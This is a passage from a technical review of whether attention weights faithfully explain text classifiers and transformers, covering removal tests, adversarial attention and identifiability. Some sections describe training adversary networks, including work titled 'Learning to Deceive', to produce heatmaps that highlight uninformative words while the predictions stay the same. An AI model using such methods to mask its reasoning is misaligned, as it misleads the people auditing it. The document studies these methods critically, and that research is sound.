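Serrano and Smith trained 24 classifiers, using six designs on each of four datasets. One dataset contains questions from Yahoo Answers on ten topics, and the others contain IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews with five or ten possible ratings. Three of the designs are hierarchical attention networks like that of Yang and colleagues, which weight the words in each sentence and then the sentences. The other three have one attention layer over all the words. In each group of three, one design has a recurrent encoder that processes the whole sequence, one has a convolutional encoder that covers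 only two neighbours on each side, and one has no encoder. Serrano and Smith tested only the last attention layer, so in the hierarchical networks they removed sentences.

To remove item i, they set its weight to zero and divided every other weight by 1 − aᵢ, so that the weights still summed to 1. The three-word review with s = (−4, −4, −4) shows why the division is needed. If "dreadful" loses its weight of 0.8 and the other weights stay at 0.1, the weighted sum goes from −4 to −0.8 and the output jumps from 0.018 to 0.31. This makes "dreadful" look essential, although the other two positions carry the same signal. The output jumps only because the weighted sum is much closer to zero than any the output layer received in training. With renormalisation, the weights are (0, 0.5, 0.5) and the output stays at 0.018.

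Serrano and Smith first compared removing the top item with removing a random one. The top item nearly always had the larger effect on the output probabilities, and most exceptions were near-ties in attention. But even when the top weight exceeded the random one by 0.4, the two effects were often almost equal. The predicted label rarely changed at all, as these figures for the hierarchical networks with recurrent encoders show:

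| Dataset | Neither removal changed the label | Only removing the top sentence changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 89.6% | 8.7% |
| IMDB | 84.2% | 12.2% |
| Amazon | 87.1% | 7.6% |
| Yelp | 87.7% | 8.9% |

In the remaining 2 to 5 per cent of texts, removing the random sentence changed the label, whether or not removing the top sentence also changed it. These figures are weaker evidence against attention than they seem, because a text may contain several sentences that are each enough to classify it. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, so removing even the most important one would not change the label.

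Serrano and Smith removed items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the label changed. If another ranking changes the label with fewer removals than the attention ranking, attention has not put the decisive items first. They compared ranking by attention with a random order, with ranking by the gradient of the winning label's probability with respect to each attention weight, and with ranking by that gradient multiplied by the attention weight.

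The gradient used here differs from Jain and Wallace's, which concerned the input words. In the two-label classifier, it works out as

∂ŷ/∂aₜ = ŷ(1 − ŷ) · sₜ

so the gradient ranking sorts positions by polarity score, which a heatmap leaves out. The product ranking sorts them by aₜsₜ, each position's actual contribution to the sum.

Removing items in order of attention usually changed the label with fewer removals than a random order did. But for ten of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention in more than half of the test texts. In all 16, it needed fewer removals than attention at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. The product ranking often needed slightly fewer than the gradient ranking.

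Part of attention's disadvantage comes from the test. A heavily weighted sentence may push against the predicted label, and removing it early delays the change of label. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that one could instead ask which items push hardest towards any label. Attention did better when only one item was removed. In 14 of the 24 models, removing the item with the highest attention weight changed the label more often than removing the item with the highest gradient. Someone who looks only at the most highlighted sentence is therefore often better served by attention than by this gradient, though the product ranking beat attention on this single-item test in all 24 models.

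The encoder's reach strongly affected how many tokens had to be removed before the label changed. In the single-layer networks with recurrent encoders, Serrano and Smith often had to remove a large share of the tokens, even though most of the attention weight usually falls on a few. With convolutional encoders, the label changed much sooner, and without an encoder sooner still. In the networks without an encoder, attention ranked the items about as well as the gradient did, or better. The texts were the same throughout, so repetition in them cannot explain the difference. The recurrent encoder apparently copies the signal from a few informative words into many hidden states, as in the example where s = (−4, −4, −4).

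Researchers still use this removal test, sometimes to support stronger conclusions. *CVTA* (2026) presents a network that predicts irregularly timed measurements and applies the test to the network's input variables. Removing the three variables with the highest weights raised the mean squared error by 0.0417, while removing those with the lowest weights had almost no effect, and the paper concludes that the weights are faithful. But zeroing a weight that is already small changes the weighted sum very little, whatever the variable contains. Serrano and Smith also found that removing high weights had more effect than removing others, and attention did worse only when they compared its ranking with another one.

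### Is it fair to overwrite the weights?

Wiegreffe and Pinter accept Jain and Wallace's correlation results but reject their shuffling and search experiments, for two reasons.

The first objection is that training adjusts the attention layer together with all the other layers, so they come to depend on one another. The attention layer computes every weight from a hidden state, using parameters that are the same for all texts. To move attention from "waste" to "was" in one review, a real network would need different parameters, which would also change the weights in other reviews. Jain and Wallace overwrote the weights directly and searched for alternatives separately for each text, so they did not show that any single network could produce them all. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that these adversarial heatmaps are not yet as plausible as the originals. They then trained networks to produce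 alternative weights across a whole dataset, and the alternatives they found were less extreme.

Jain and Wallace concede part of this, writing that the adversarial weights might be unlikely under the attention layer itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter first published their objections as a blog post, and Jain and Wallace revised their paper after the online discussion that followed. The two sides later presented the dispute in a joint talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (Jain and Wiegreffe, 2023), which includes Jain's reply to this objection. He agrees that researchers should study the attention model and not a single heatmap, but asks why they then show heatmaps for a handful of examples. This is a good question, because a printed heatmap shows only the weights, and it is hard to interpret if the weights have no meaning apart from the parameters that produced them.

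Overwriting the weights also gives the output layer weighted sums unlike those it received in training. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) tested how much this matters by giving every word the same weight, either during both training and testing or only during testing. On IMDB, accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points in the first case and by 6.3 in the second. Averaged over four datasets and two network designs, the losses were about 0.5 and 3.9 points. A network trained with equal weights can therefore do almost as well as one with learned weights, and most of the loss comes from changing the weights after training.

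Such a mismatch would normally make predictions less stable, so it is a poor explanation for the small changes that Jain and Wallace observed. Some of the large changes in the diabetes notes, however, may come from the unfamiliar sums. Unchanged outputs also call for some caution, because an output layer can give the same answer to an unfamiliar sum for reasons that have little to do with how it handles real texts.

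Wiegreffe and Pinter's second objection is that an explanation need not be the only one. They argue that the network still used one particular set of weights, even if others would have produced the same prediction. They also find it unsurprising that others exist. A two-label classifier uses 179 weights to reduce an average IMDB review to a single number. An optimiser that can adjust all 179 for each review separately only has to make them add up to 1 and keep the output nearly the same. In question answering on CNN news articles, the task with the most possible answers, the weights were much harder to change without changing the answer. In the question-answering examples, the adversarial weights tended to fall on another occurrence of the right word, so they hardly gave a different explanation.

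Jain and Wallace accept that a prediction may have several plausible explanations. They would want the model to highlight all of them, but they acknowledge that someone else might be satisfied with one sufficient explanation. In the joint talk, Jain replies by asking whether attention shows which of several possible causes the model used.

Whether an unchanged output counts against attention as an explanation depends on why the output stayed the same. Suppose a review contains "dreadful, boring, awful" and the encoder does not mix words, with s = (−4, 0, −4). Moving nearly all the weight from "dreadful" to "awful" leaves the output almost unchanged, but the original heatmap still correctly marks the word that supplied the evidence. If the encoder has instead copied "dreadful" into the hidden state at "film", moving the weight there also leaves the output unchanged, but the new heatmap marks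 the wrong word. TVD is near zero in both cases, so Jain and Wallace's experiments cannot distinguish them. Serrano and Smith's comparison of encoders suggests that copying, the less favourable case for attention, accounts for much of the stability in recurrent networks.

### Texts and pairs of texts

Vashishth and colleagues think the dispute began with the wrong kind of task, single-text classification. The query in that task is a vector that stays the same for every text, so the raw score at a position depends only on the hidden state there. They describe attention in this case as a gate that scales each hidden state up or down according to that state's content. When the input is a pair of texts, the weights over one text also depend on the other, so the same word in a paragraph can receive a high weight for one question and a low weight for another.

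Researchers shuffled the weights of trained networks on tasks involving single texts and pairs of texts. Accuracy on single texts fell by an average of 4.2 percentage points, ranging from under one point on AG News to 10.7 on Yelp. On SNLI, where the network decides whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell by about 41 points. On bAbI, a set of simple artificial stories with questions, it fell by 65 to 69 points. The researchers concluded that attention reflects a model's reasoning on pairs of texts but not on single texts.

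The design of the networks for sentence pairs weakens this conclusion. In the basic version, the second sentence serves as the query, and the output layer receives only the weighted sum over the first sentence, so the second sentence can influence the prediction only through the attention weights. Shuffling these weights cuts the network off from half of its input, and accuracy on SNLI falls from 75.7 per cent to about 35, close to chance for three labels. The drop shows that the network needs its attention layer, but not that the word with the highest weight in a given example mattered most. Jain and Wallace's results on SNLI also weaken the conclusion, since they found adversarial weights for many pairs there too. In one example, such weights changed the output by only 0.002.

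The second weakness is in the argument about gates. A gate can still have a large effect on the output, and showing which hidden states it lets through could explain that output well. Jain and Wallace's averaging encoder and Serrano and Smith's networks without an encoder also compute each weight from one hidden state, yet their weights agree fairly well with other measures of importance. The encoder's mixing of words explains the poor results on single texts better than the fixed query does.

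Vashishth and colleagues also asked people whether the three words with the highest weights were relevant to the prediction. On IMDB, the words were relevant for 84 per cent of reviews with the original weights and 12 per cent with shuffled weights, but accuracy fell only from 91 to 84 per cent. On bAbI, accuracy fell from 98 to 24 per cent. So a classifier can produce sensible heatmaps for film reviews while depending very little on the attention weights, which makes the heatmaps plausible but unfaithful explanations. In one review, "This is a great movie. Too bad it is not available on home video", the top words were "great", "too" and "bad", which include both positive and negative sentiment.

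Vashishth and colleagues did not find this contrast between single texts and pairs in BERT. Shuffling the attention weights in more and more of its layers lowered accuracy substantially, even on single texts. They attribute this to BERT computing attention between each token and every other token, so that a weight no longer depends on one position alone. A simpler reason is that attention is the only way for information to pass between positions in a transformer, so shuffling it disrupts the encoder itself. The result confirms that BERT depends on its attention weights, but it does not validate the usual heatmap, which shows a single row from the last layer.

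### Redirecting attention in language models

*Concept-Grounded Attention* (2026) describes a method that uses a graph of concepts to alter attention in models that generate text. The paper treats a change in the attention weights as necessary but not sufficient evidence that the generated text will change, so it also compares the outputs.

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested whether extra attention changes the behavior of models that predict the next token from the preceding text (GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two LLaMA models). They hypothesized that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks carry information forward through a sentence. If so, more attention to these tokens should help a model use earlier text.

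They added a constant to the raw scores of these tokens before the softmax, in every layer and head:

aⱼ = exp(eⱼ + δ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ + δₖ)

The formula gives the new weight of a function token j, where δₖ equals δ if token k is a function token and 0 otherwise. With δ = 2, the average attention to function tokens rose by 16 to 24 per cent. GPT-2 and the smaller LLaMA model did not improve significantly at any distance. OPT-1.3B improved by an average of 1.6 percentage points over short distances but got slightly worse over long ones, so its net change was about zero. The larger LLaMA model got worse by up to 5 points, but Dangal and Shakya ran it with only two random seeds and call that result preliminary.

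Inserting commas at clause boundaries did help in some cases. At a distance of 80 tokens, commas lowered GPT-2's probability for the target word by only a quarter as much as random content words did. In the larger LLaMA model, they moved the target word up thousands of places in the ranking of possible next words. Dangal and Shakya attribute this to the hidden state that each new comma adds, in which the model can gather information. They say that redirecting attention only changes how much the model draws on existing tokens. They conclude that function words contribute through their hidden states rather than through the attention they receive.

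This setting differs from text classification in several ways. Jain and Wallace replaced the weights in one layer and kept the hidden states fixed, so they could attribute any change in the label to those weights. Dangal and Shakya's constant acts in every layer, so it also alters the hidden states that later layers receive. The output is one of tens of thousands of possible tokens instead of one of two labels. Dangal and Shakya also studied averages over many texts and all heads, while a heatmap is supposed to explain one prediction.

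Their evidence for the conclusion is also weaker than the average results suggest. They confirmed that attention had shifted only between tokens five positions apart, although many of the improvements that were expected but did not appear were at distances of 40 to 90 tokens. Extra attention to function words takes attention away from all other words, so gains and losses could cancel out. Because they applied the same constant to every head, the experiment could also have missed a benefit confined to the few heads that track function words.

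## What retraining with different attention shows

Overwriting the attention weights of a trained classifier leaves its other layers adjusted to the old weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter avoided this problem by training new networks, so that the other layers could adapt. In their conference talk, they said attention should meet three requirements if it is a faithful explanation. It should be necessary to the network, it should be hard to manipulate, and its weights should still be useful outside the network that produced them.

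They kept Jain and Wallace's BiLSTM with additive attention and used six of the same datasets, leaving out the drug tweets because some had disappeared from the internet. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of texts labelled positive that really are positive) with recall (the share of positive texts that the network finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

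### Equal weights for every word

The simplest of Wiegreffe and Pinter's four experiments fixes every attention weight at 1/T, where T is the number of words, during both training and testing. They argue that if the network performs as well this way, the dataset can't help settle whether attention explains predictions, because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On such a dataset, Jain and Wallace's finding that predictions stay the same when attention weights change would not count against attention as an explanation.

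In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) also tried equal weights in a similar network, but they first trained it with learned weights. The table shows both results, with losses in hundredths of F1.

| Dataset | F1, learned weights | F1, trained with equal weights | Loss | Loss if equal weights come in after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 6.9 | F1 falls to 0 |
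| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 3.9 | 21.6 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 2.3 | 10.0 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.8 | 9.8 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.4 | 2.3 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the two news datasets and kept SST as a borderline case. Equal attention weights reduced performance most on the diabetes notes, where Jain and Wallace also had the most trouble finding other weights that preserved the prediction.

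The last column shows that a network can depend on its attention weights even if training with equal weights causes only a small loss. On 20 Newsgroups, a network trained with equal weights loses less than one point, while a network trained with learned weights loses almost ten when those weights are replaced. Some of the larger loss occurs because the output layer receives sums unlike those it was trained on, as in the similar comparison by Vashishth and colleagues. Still, training with equal weights shows only whether the task requires learned attention. Someone debugging a finished classifier needs to know whether that classifier uses it, so the news datasets are still relevant to debugging.

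A large drop in performance without learned attention doesn't show that the heatmaps are faithful either. On the clinical notes that Jain and colleagues studied, attention improved the predictions considerably, but its weights still ranked words differently from gradients.

The effect of changing attention weights also depends on the encoder's depth. In preliminary experiments on IMDB, Tutek and Šnajder found that switching to equal weights after training lowered performance by 10.0 points with one LSTM layer, 3.1 with two and 1.2 with three. Extra layers give the encoder more chances to spread information across positions, which would make it less important which positions receive attention.

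Translation depends on learned attention more than most of these classification tasks do. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained networks to translate English into German. Their BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, was 24.4 with learned attention and 18.5 with equal attention weights.

### Eight random seeds

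A number called the seed determines the random parameters from which training starts. Networks trained from different seeds usually perform about equally well but differ in detail. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight networks from different seeds and measured how far their attention weights diverged from the original network's on each text. They argue that such a baseline is necessary to tell whether the weights in an adversarial heatmap are unusually different.

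On SST, the attention weights stayed close to the original whatever the seed. On notes without the diabetes code, they varied widely, which makes Jain and Wallace's very different adversarial weights for those notes less surprising. They probably varied because few words indicate the absence of diabetes, so the network has no particular word to weight heavily.

This variation can also be a reason to doubt heatmaps. If a hospital retrained its classifier from a new seed and got the same diagnoses with different words highlighted, its doctors would reasonably ask which words mattered. They couldn't tell from the seed experiment, because both heatmaps could be right if the two networks rely on different words, but one or both could also be wrong.

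The starting parameters can determine whether a heatmap highlights anything. Tutek and Šnajder found that dot-product attention always converged to equal weights when they used their software's default initial values. When they instead drew the initial query parameters from a standard normal distribution, the network learned weights that distinguished between words. They suspect that the small default values made the raw scores too similar. So a flat heatmap may result from a software setting rather than a lack of important words in the text.

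### Lending the weights to a simpler network

To test whether the attention weights carry information about the words themselves, Wiegreffe and Pinter replaced the LSTM with Jain and Wallace's averaging encoder, which processes each word separately. They supplied fixed attention weights for each text from outside the new network and trained the rest of it to classify.

Suppose an LSTM reading "Dreadful little film" has carried the negative signal to the last position and has weights of (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). A word-by-word network with these weights draws mostly on "film", which reveals little about the reviewer's opinion. With weights of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), it draws mostly on "dreadful" and can classify the review easily. The LSTM's weights should therefore help the simpler network only if they tend to fall on words that are informative by themselves.

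These are the F1 scores of the word-by-word network with four sources of weights:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the word-by-word network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

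On all four datasets, the simpler network performed better with the original LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. With the LSTM's weights, it also outperformed an LSTM with equal weights, by 0.905 to 0.879 on IMDB. Of the four experiments, this one gives the best evidence for attention. It suggests that ordinary training does not usually put the largest weights on words like "film", although the encoder could carry the signal there.

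But attention weights can help a second network even if the first network did not rely on the highlighted words. Suppose a review contains the phrase "a dreadful film by Smith", and the LSTM has learned that Smith's films get bad reviews. The LSTM could carry that signal to the position of "dreadful" and put a large weight there. The word-by-word network would then classify the review correctly from "dreadful", even though the LSTM based its prediction on "Smith".

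The weights can also carry information that the words lack, because they come from an LSTM that has processed the whole text. Their pattern may itself reveal the label. For example, the LSTM could put all the weight on a comma in positive reviews and on a full stop in negative ones, and the simpler network could then classify every review from its punctuation. The results show no sign of anything so extreme, but some of the advantage over self-learned weights could come from this kind of leak.

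The bottom row of the table uses weights from LSTMs that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to imitate the original LSTM's predictions while using different attention. On SST and IMDB, these adversarial weights did much worse than equal weights. For comparison, labelling every text positive would give an F1 of about 0.67 on either dataset. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the adversarial weights are not as good as the originals, because they lack information about which words are useful.

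That is correct, but the adversarial LSTM scored 0.905 on IMDB with the same attention weights that gave the simpler network 0.700. A BiLSTM can therefore classify reviews as well as the original while its heatmap highlights words that are of little use on their own. For someone who reads heatmaps, this result is more worrying than reassuring.

Anaemia is the only dataset where the adversarial weights worked as well as the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the data. Most of the notes are positive, and positive notes tend to contain a handful of words that reveal the diagnosis, so an adversary cannot easily shift attention to other words. The adversarial weights did diverge less from the original ones on Anaemia, by about 0.58 on average, compared with more than 0.61 on the other datasets.

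The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Labelling every note positive would give an F1 of only 0.78, so the uneven data cannot account for a score of 0.932. The difference in divergence is also small compared with the difference in results. Perhaps the adversary moved most of its attention weight but left enough on the few most predictive words to classify the notes. An average divergence would not show this.

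### Training a whole network to highlight other words

Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights separately for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained one complete network, the adversary, whose parameters had to work for every text. For each training text it minimised

L = TVD(ŷ′, ŷ) − λ · KL(a′ ‖ a)

where ŷ and a are the original network's prediction and attention weights, and ŷ′ and a′ are the adversary's. TVD is the change in the prediction. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the new weights are from the old ones:

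KL(a′ ‖ a) = Σₜ a′ₜ ln(a′ₜ/aₜ)

The adversary is trained to match the original model's predictions while using different attention weights, and λ sets how much the second goal counts. At λ = 0, it is trained only to match the predictions. A higher λ lets its predictions differ more from the original's if its attention also differs more.

Suppose the original weights for "Dreadful little film" are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the adversary moves all the weight to "film". KL is then ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3, which at λ = 0.001 lowers the loss by 0.0023. If the hidden states stayed as they were, with s = (−5, 0, 0), the output would jump from 0.018 to 0.5, which would raise the loss by far more than 0.0023. But the encoder is also being trained, and if it learns to encode the negative signal in the hidden state for "film", the output can stay at 0.018 while the loss still falls by 0.0023.

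For each dataset, the table shows the adversary with the best F1 among those whose average attention divergence (JSD, which cannot exceed 0.693) was above 0.4. The last two columns show the results after Wiegreffe and Pinter raised λ to 0.01.

| Dataset | Original F1 | Adversary F1 | TVD | JSD | F1 at λ = 0.01 | JSD at λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 | 0.643 | 0.693 |
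| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 | 0.872 | 0.693 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 | 0.821 | 0.624 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 | 0.885 | 0.691 |

On IMDB, the adversary in the middle columns used λ = 0.0008. An imitator with λ = 0 had a TVD of 0.011 and a JSD of 0.043, so moving the attention much further away added only 0.003 to the average change in the prediction. Even at λ = 0.01, when its attention hardly overlapped with the original's, the IMDB adversary did slightly better than a network with equal weights. The diabetes classifier was harder to imitate in this way and lost 13 points of F1 at that setting. (Wiegreffe and Pinter picked the best adversaries by their scores on the test texts, so small gains over the original mean nothing.)

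Wiegreffe and Pinter also plotted TVD against JSD for many values of λ. A curve that rises steeply from the start would support attention as an explanation, because it would mean that different weights produce different predictions. Most curves stayed low and rose late. They accept that this supports the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but they found that the text-by-text search had made this look much easier than it is. In a review praising "brilliant and moving performances", that search put all the weight on one word, while the trained adversary gave several words more than 0.1 each.

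Other adversaries had more extreme attention scores. Pruthi and colleagues used this method to train one on short biographies of doctors. For most texts, it concentrated attention on a single uninformative word. The formula encourages this because KL divergence is largest when all the weight falls on the word that originally had the least.

Tutek and Šnajder repeated the experiment and found it hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the adversary learns from the original network's predictions instead of the true labels, so it also has to copy the original's mistakes. They think this makes it rely on similar patterns in the data and so produce similar attention. If so, the experiment understates how much attention can vary. Second, a high JSD does not distinguish a misleading heatmap from a reasonable alternative, such as one that shades "awful" instead of "dreadful".

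A repeat of the experiment used networks that had also learned to predict masked words from their context, which encourages each hidden state to retain information about its own word. Adversaries of these networks generally had to change the predictions more to achieve the same divergence in attention. This fits the view that adversaries succeed by moving information between positions.

Wen and colleagues' second models were adversaries of this kind. Across seven classification datasets, their average JSD ranged from 0.19 on the drug tweets to 0.66 on AG News, and their accuracy was close to that of ordinary networks. The method did not produce clearly different attention for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. This agrees with Vashishth and colleagues' finding that models depend more on attention in tasks with pairs of texts, although failing to find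 an adversary does not prove that none exists.

How much a successful adversary proves depends on whether models that make the same predictions must reach them in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg cite the experiment as an example of disproof by counterexample that relies on this assumption. But the adversary has a different encoder, and training it does not change how the original model made its prediction, so the original's heatmap may still explain that prediction correctly.

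The adversary therefore shows only what a network other than the original could do. It still refutes the argument that a heatmap must highlight the responsible words because the network computes its output from the attention weights. Pruthi and colleagues similarly found, with both LSTM networks and BERT, that low attention on a word does not guarantee that the model ignores it. Ordinary training does not reward a network for moving its attention away from useful words, so these results do not show how often an ordinary heatmap is misleading.

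In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, a summary for general readers, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020) write that how faithfully attention explains predictions depends on the task and dataset, and they recommend testing each case separately. This is sensible advice for a developer, but their experiments can give only part of the answer because none of them directly identifies the words behind a particular prediction.

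### Transformers and other languages

Later studies have applied some of these ideas to transformers. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, tested BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. For each attention head, they averaged its tables of weights over many texts and used the average table for every text. They kept the model's other parameters fixed and trained a new classifier on top.

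Models without any text-specific attention performed on average 8 per cent worse than the originals. The smaller RoBERTa model's accuracy dropped from 0.91 to 0.87 on film-review sentences, and from 0.78 to 0.69 on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Replacing only half of the attention heads usually reduced performance very little. Models with better original scores lost more, which suggests that they relied more on text-specific attention.

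The fixed weights still mixed information between positions, mostly between neighbours. When each token could draw only on itself, RoBERTa's accuracy on film reviews fell to 0.80. So mixing helps, but much of the benefit does not depend on choosing different weights for each text, and a heatmap displays those text-specific weights. Developers usually fine-tune models for their tasks, but Hassid and colleagues did not, and they note that attention might behave differently after fine-tuning.

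In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch with random attention weights that never changed. On Yelp reviews, this model classified sentiment with 92.56 per cent accuracy, compared with 90.55 per cent for a standard transformer. But its accuracy was 11.24 per cent at looking up a value in a list of up to 30 pairs, a task on which the standard model scored 100 per cent. By Wiegreffe and Pinter's criterion, sentiment classification can therefore be a poor test of attention as explanation in transformers too.

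*SEAT* (2022), which proposes a more stable form of attention, reports that changing the random seed altered BERT's attention weights on IMDB but hardly changed its predictions.

Wiegreffe and Pinter used only English texts and left other languages to future work, and the six tasks in the study by Hassid and colleagues were also in English. *ICE* (2026) evaluates attention and gradients in seven language models and six languages, but it intervenes on existing models without retraining them. For French, one model's faithfulness score was 59.6 per cent with attention and 73.4 per cent with gradients. For German, another model scored 82.7 per cent with attention and 80.4 per cent with gradients. These figures suggest that the faithfulness of attention varies with the model and perhaps the language, but they cannot show whether a retrained model would make the same predictions with different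 attention.

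## What the mathematics says attention weights can measure

Experiments can show that one network's attention weights are a poor guide to its predictions, but not whether the same will be true of the next network. The formulas partly answer that question, because they show what happens to a weight after the softmax. They give four reasons why a word's weight need not equal its contribution. First, weights have no sign. Second, each weight multiplies a vector whose length and direction the heatmap doesn't show. These two reasons apply to every network in this literature. Third, any encoder mixes the words, and the mixing increases with depth. Fourth, different weights can give exactly the same output, depending on the length of the text.

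### How much of a word is left in its hidden state

Jain and Wallace suspected that a BiLSTM's hidden states mix words. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured the mixing in BERT. They took the derivative of each hidden state with respect to each token's input vector, and expressed its size as a share of the total:

cᵢⱼ = ‖∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂hⱼ/∂xₖ‖

Here cᵢⱼ is the share of token i in the hidden state at position j. A token's median share in its own hidden state was 30.6 per cent after the first layer, 14.4 per cent after the sixth and 10.7 per cent after the last. In the last two layers, another token had a larger share than the position's own token at about 30 per cent of positions.

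The texts averaged 58 tokens, so 10.7 per cent is still about six times an equal share. Brunner and colleagues also trained a linear map to recover each token from its final hidden state. It picked the closest token in the same text and was right 93 per cent of the time. A last-layer hidden state therefore usually identifies its word, but an attention weight on that state applies to everything mixed into it, including information from other words. The shares are estimates, because a derivative measures only sensitivity to small changes, and they come from BERT before any fine-tuning for classification.

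### Different weights, identical output

Jain and Wallace looked for other attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. Brunner and colleagues argue that in transformers, other weights can even leave a head's output exactly the same, so the later layers also stay the same.

Different attention weights can give the same output. Suppose a head takes a weighted sum of three one-number vectors, 0, 1 and 2, one for each word. The weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give 1, but a heatmap would highlight the middle word for the first set and the two outer words for the second. Both sets work because the three weights have to meet only two conditions, that they sum to 1 and that the output is 1.

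In general, let T be the matrix whose rows are the vectors that the head adds up, one row per token. A change d in the weights has no effect if

dT = 0 and Σₜ dₜ = 0

In the smaller BERT model, T has at most 64 independent columns, so the weights for a text of n tokens can move freely in at least n − 65 independent directions. If every word is one token, that is at least 114 directions for an average IMDB review of 179 words, but normally none for a 19-word SST sentence. The softmax makes every weight positive, so the weights all stay positive after a small enough step in a free direction.

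Brunner and colleagues proposed effective attention, which is what remains after subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect. It matched raw attention on Wikipedia passages of up to 64 tokens and diverged as they got longer. In the middle layers, raw attention peaks at the separator token that BERT places after each text, but effective attention does not.

Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, repeated the comparison with BERT fine-tuned on five tasks. Separators and punctuation again lost much of their weight, but the classification token did not, although Brunner and colleagues had suggested from a single example that it would. The separator stayed prominent only on SST-2, the one task with single sentences, probably because most of those sentences are far shorter than 64 tokens. Effective weights can also be negative or greater than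 1, so readers can't interpret them as shares.

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) published the main reply, *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*. Brunner and colleagues had allowed any positive weights that sum to 1, but an attention head cannot produce all of them. It computes its table of raw scores from queries and keys of 64 numbers each, which limits the table's rank to 64. Bhardwaj and colleagues used Brunner and colleagues' method to build 1,000 alternative tables of weights for each of a set of IMDB reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. All of these tables would have required raw scores of rank above 64, so the head could not have produced any of them.

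This result does not rule out alternatives that a head can produce, because tables built from random numbers would hardly ever have a low rank anyway. Bhardwaj and colleagues accept that the weights may still not be unique, but a rough count supports their case. With the keys fixed, a row of weights depends on a query of 64 numbers, and the head's output also has 64 degrees of freedom. Since there are as many equations as unknowns, one would expect at most a few isolated alternatives rather than the infinite families of the original argument.

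They also tried value vectors of 512 numbers, which removed the free directions for reviews of up to about 380 tokens. With keys of the usual size, this design reached 87.7 per cent accuracy on IMDB, compared with 80.3 per cent for the ordinary design, though the longer vectors also gave it more parameters.

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, want unique weights for a different reason. They hold that a faithful explanation must support the claim that different weights would have given a different prediction. They take Brunner and colleagues' projection, add the condition that the weights sum to 1, and call the result efficient attention. Efficient weights can be negative even in simple cases, although the paper offers a proof that they never are. For the one-dimensional vectors 0, 1 and 10 with weights (0.01, 0.01, 0.98), the efficient weights are (−0.038,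 0.063, 0.975).

Any two sets of weights that give the same head output have the same efficient attention, because the projection depends only on the vectors and that output. This uniqueness doesn't show that the words with large projected weights were responsible for the prediction. Naim and Asher concede that having many equivalent sets of weights may be harmless in text classification, where several passages of a review can each be enough to classify it.

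Identifiability is therefore a weaker objection to heatmaps than it first appeared. The problem rarely arises for short texts, and for longer texts, an attention head cannot produce most of the known alternative weights. But even unique weights can mislead for the other three reasons.

### No sign and no label

The heatmap of "Dreadful little film" would look the same if the classifier counted "dreadful" in the film's favour. The problem is worse with more than two labels. A classifier that sorts questions into ten topics usually computes one set of weights per text, so the same heatmap has to explain both why a question is about sport and why it is not about health. Mullenbach and colleagues avoid this by computing separate weights for each diagnosis code, but those weights still do not distinguish evidence for a code from evidence against it.

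*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* cites a proof by Ethayarajh and Jurafsky that attention weights cannot be Shapley values, the scores from game theory that SHAP is based on. One obstacle is that a word that never changes the output must have a Shapley value of zero, but the softmax gives every word a positive weight.

Multiplying each weight by its gradient supplies the missing sign, as in Serrano and Smith's product ranking, which sorts positions by their signed contributions aₜsₜ. For transformers, *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks* multiplies each weight by the derivative of the chosen label's score and averages over layers and heads. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) combines gradients with relevance scores for each attention head. Both methods produce a separate heatmap for each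 label and discard negative contributions during the calculation. Each heatmap therefore shows what supported its label, and seeing what counted against that label requires a second heatmap for the competing label.

### Weight times vector

An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by a weight and adds up the results, so the size of a token's contribution depends on both its weight and the length of its vector. If the first token has a weight of 0.6 and a vector of length 0.1, it adds a vector of length 0.06. If the second has a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 5, it adds one of length 0.5, which is more than eight times as long, although the first token has six times the weight in the heatmap.

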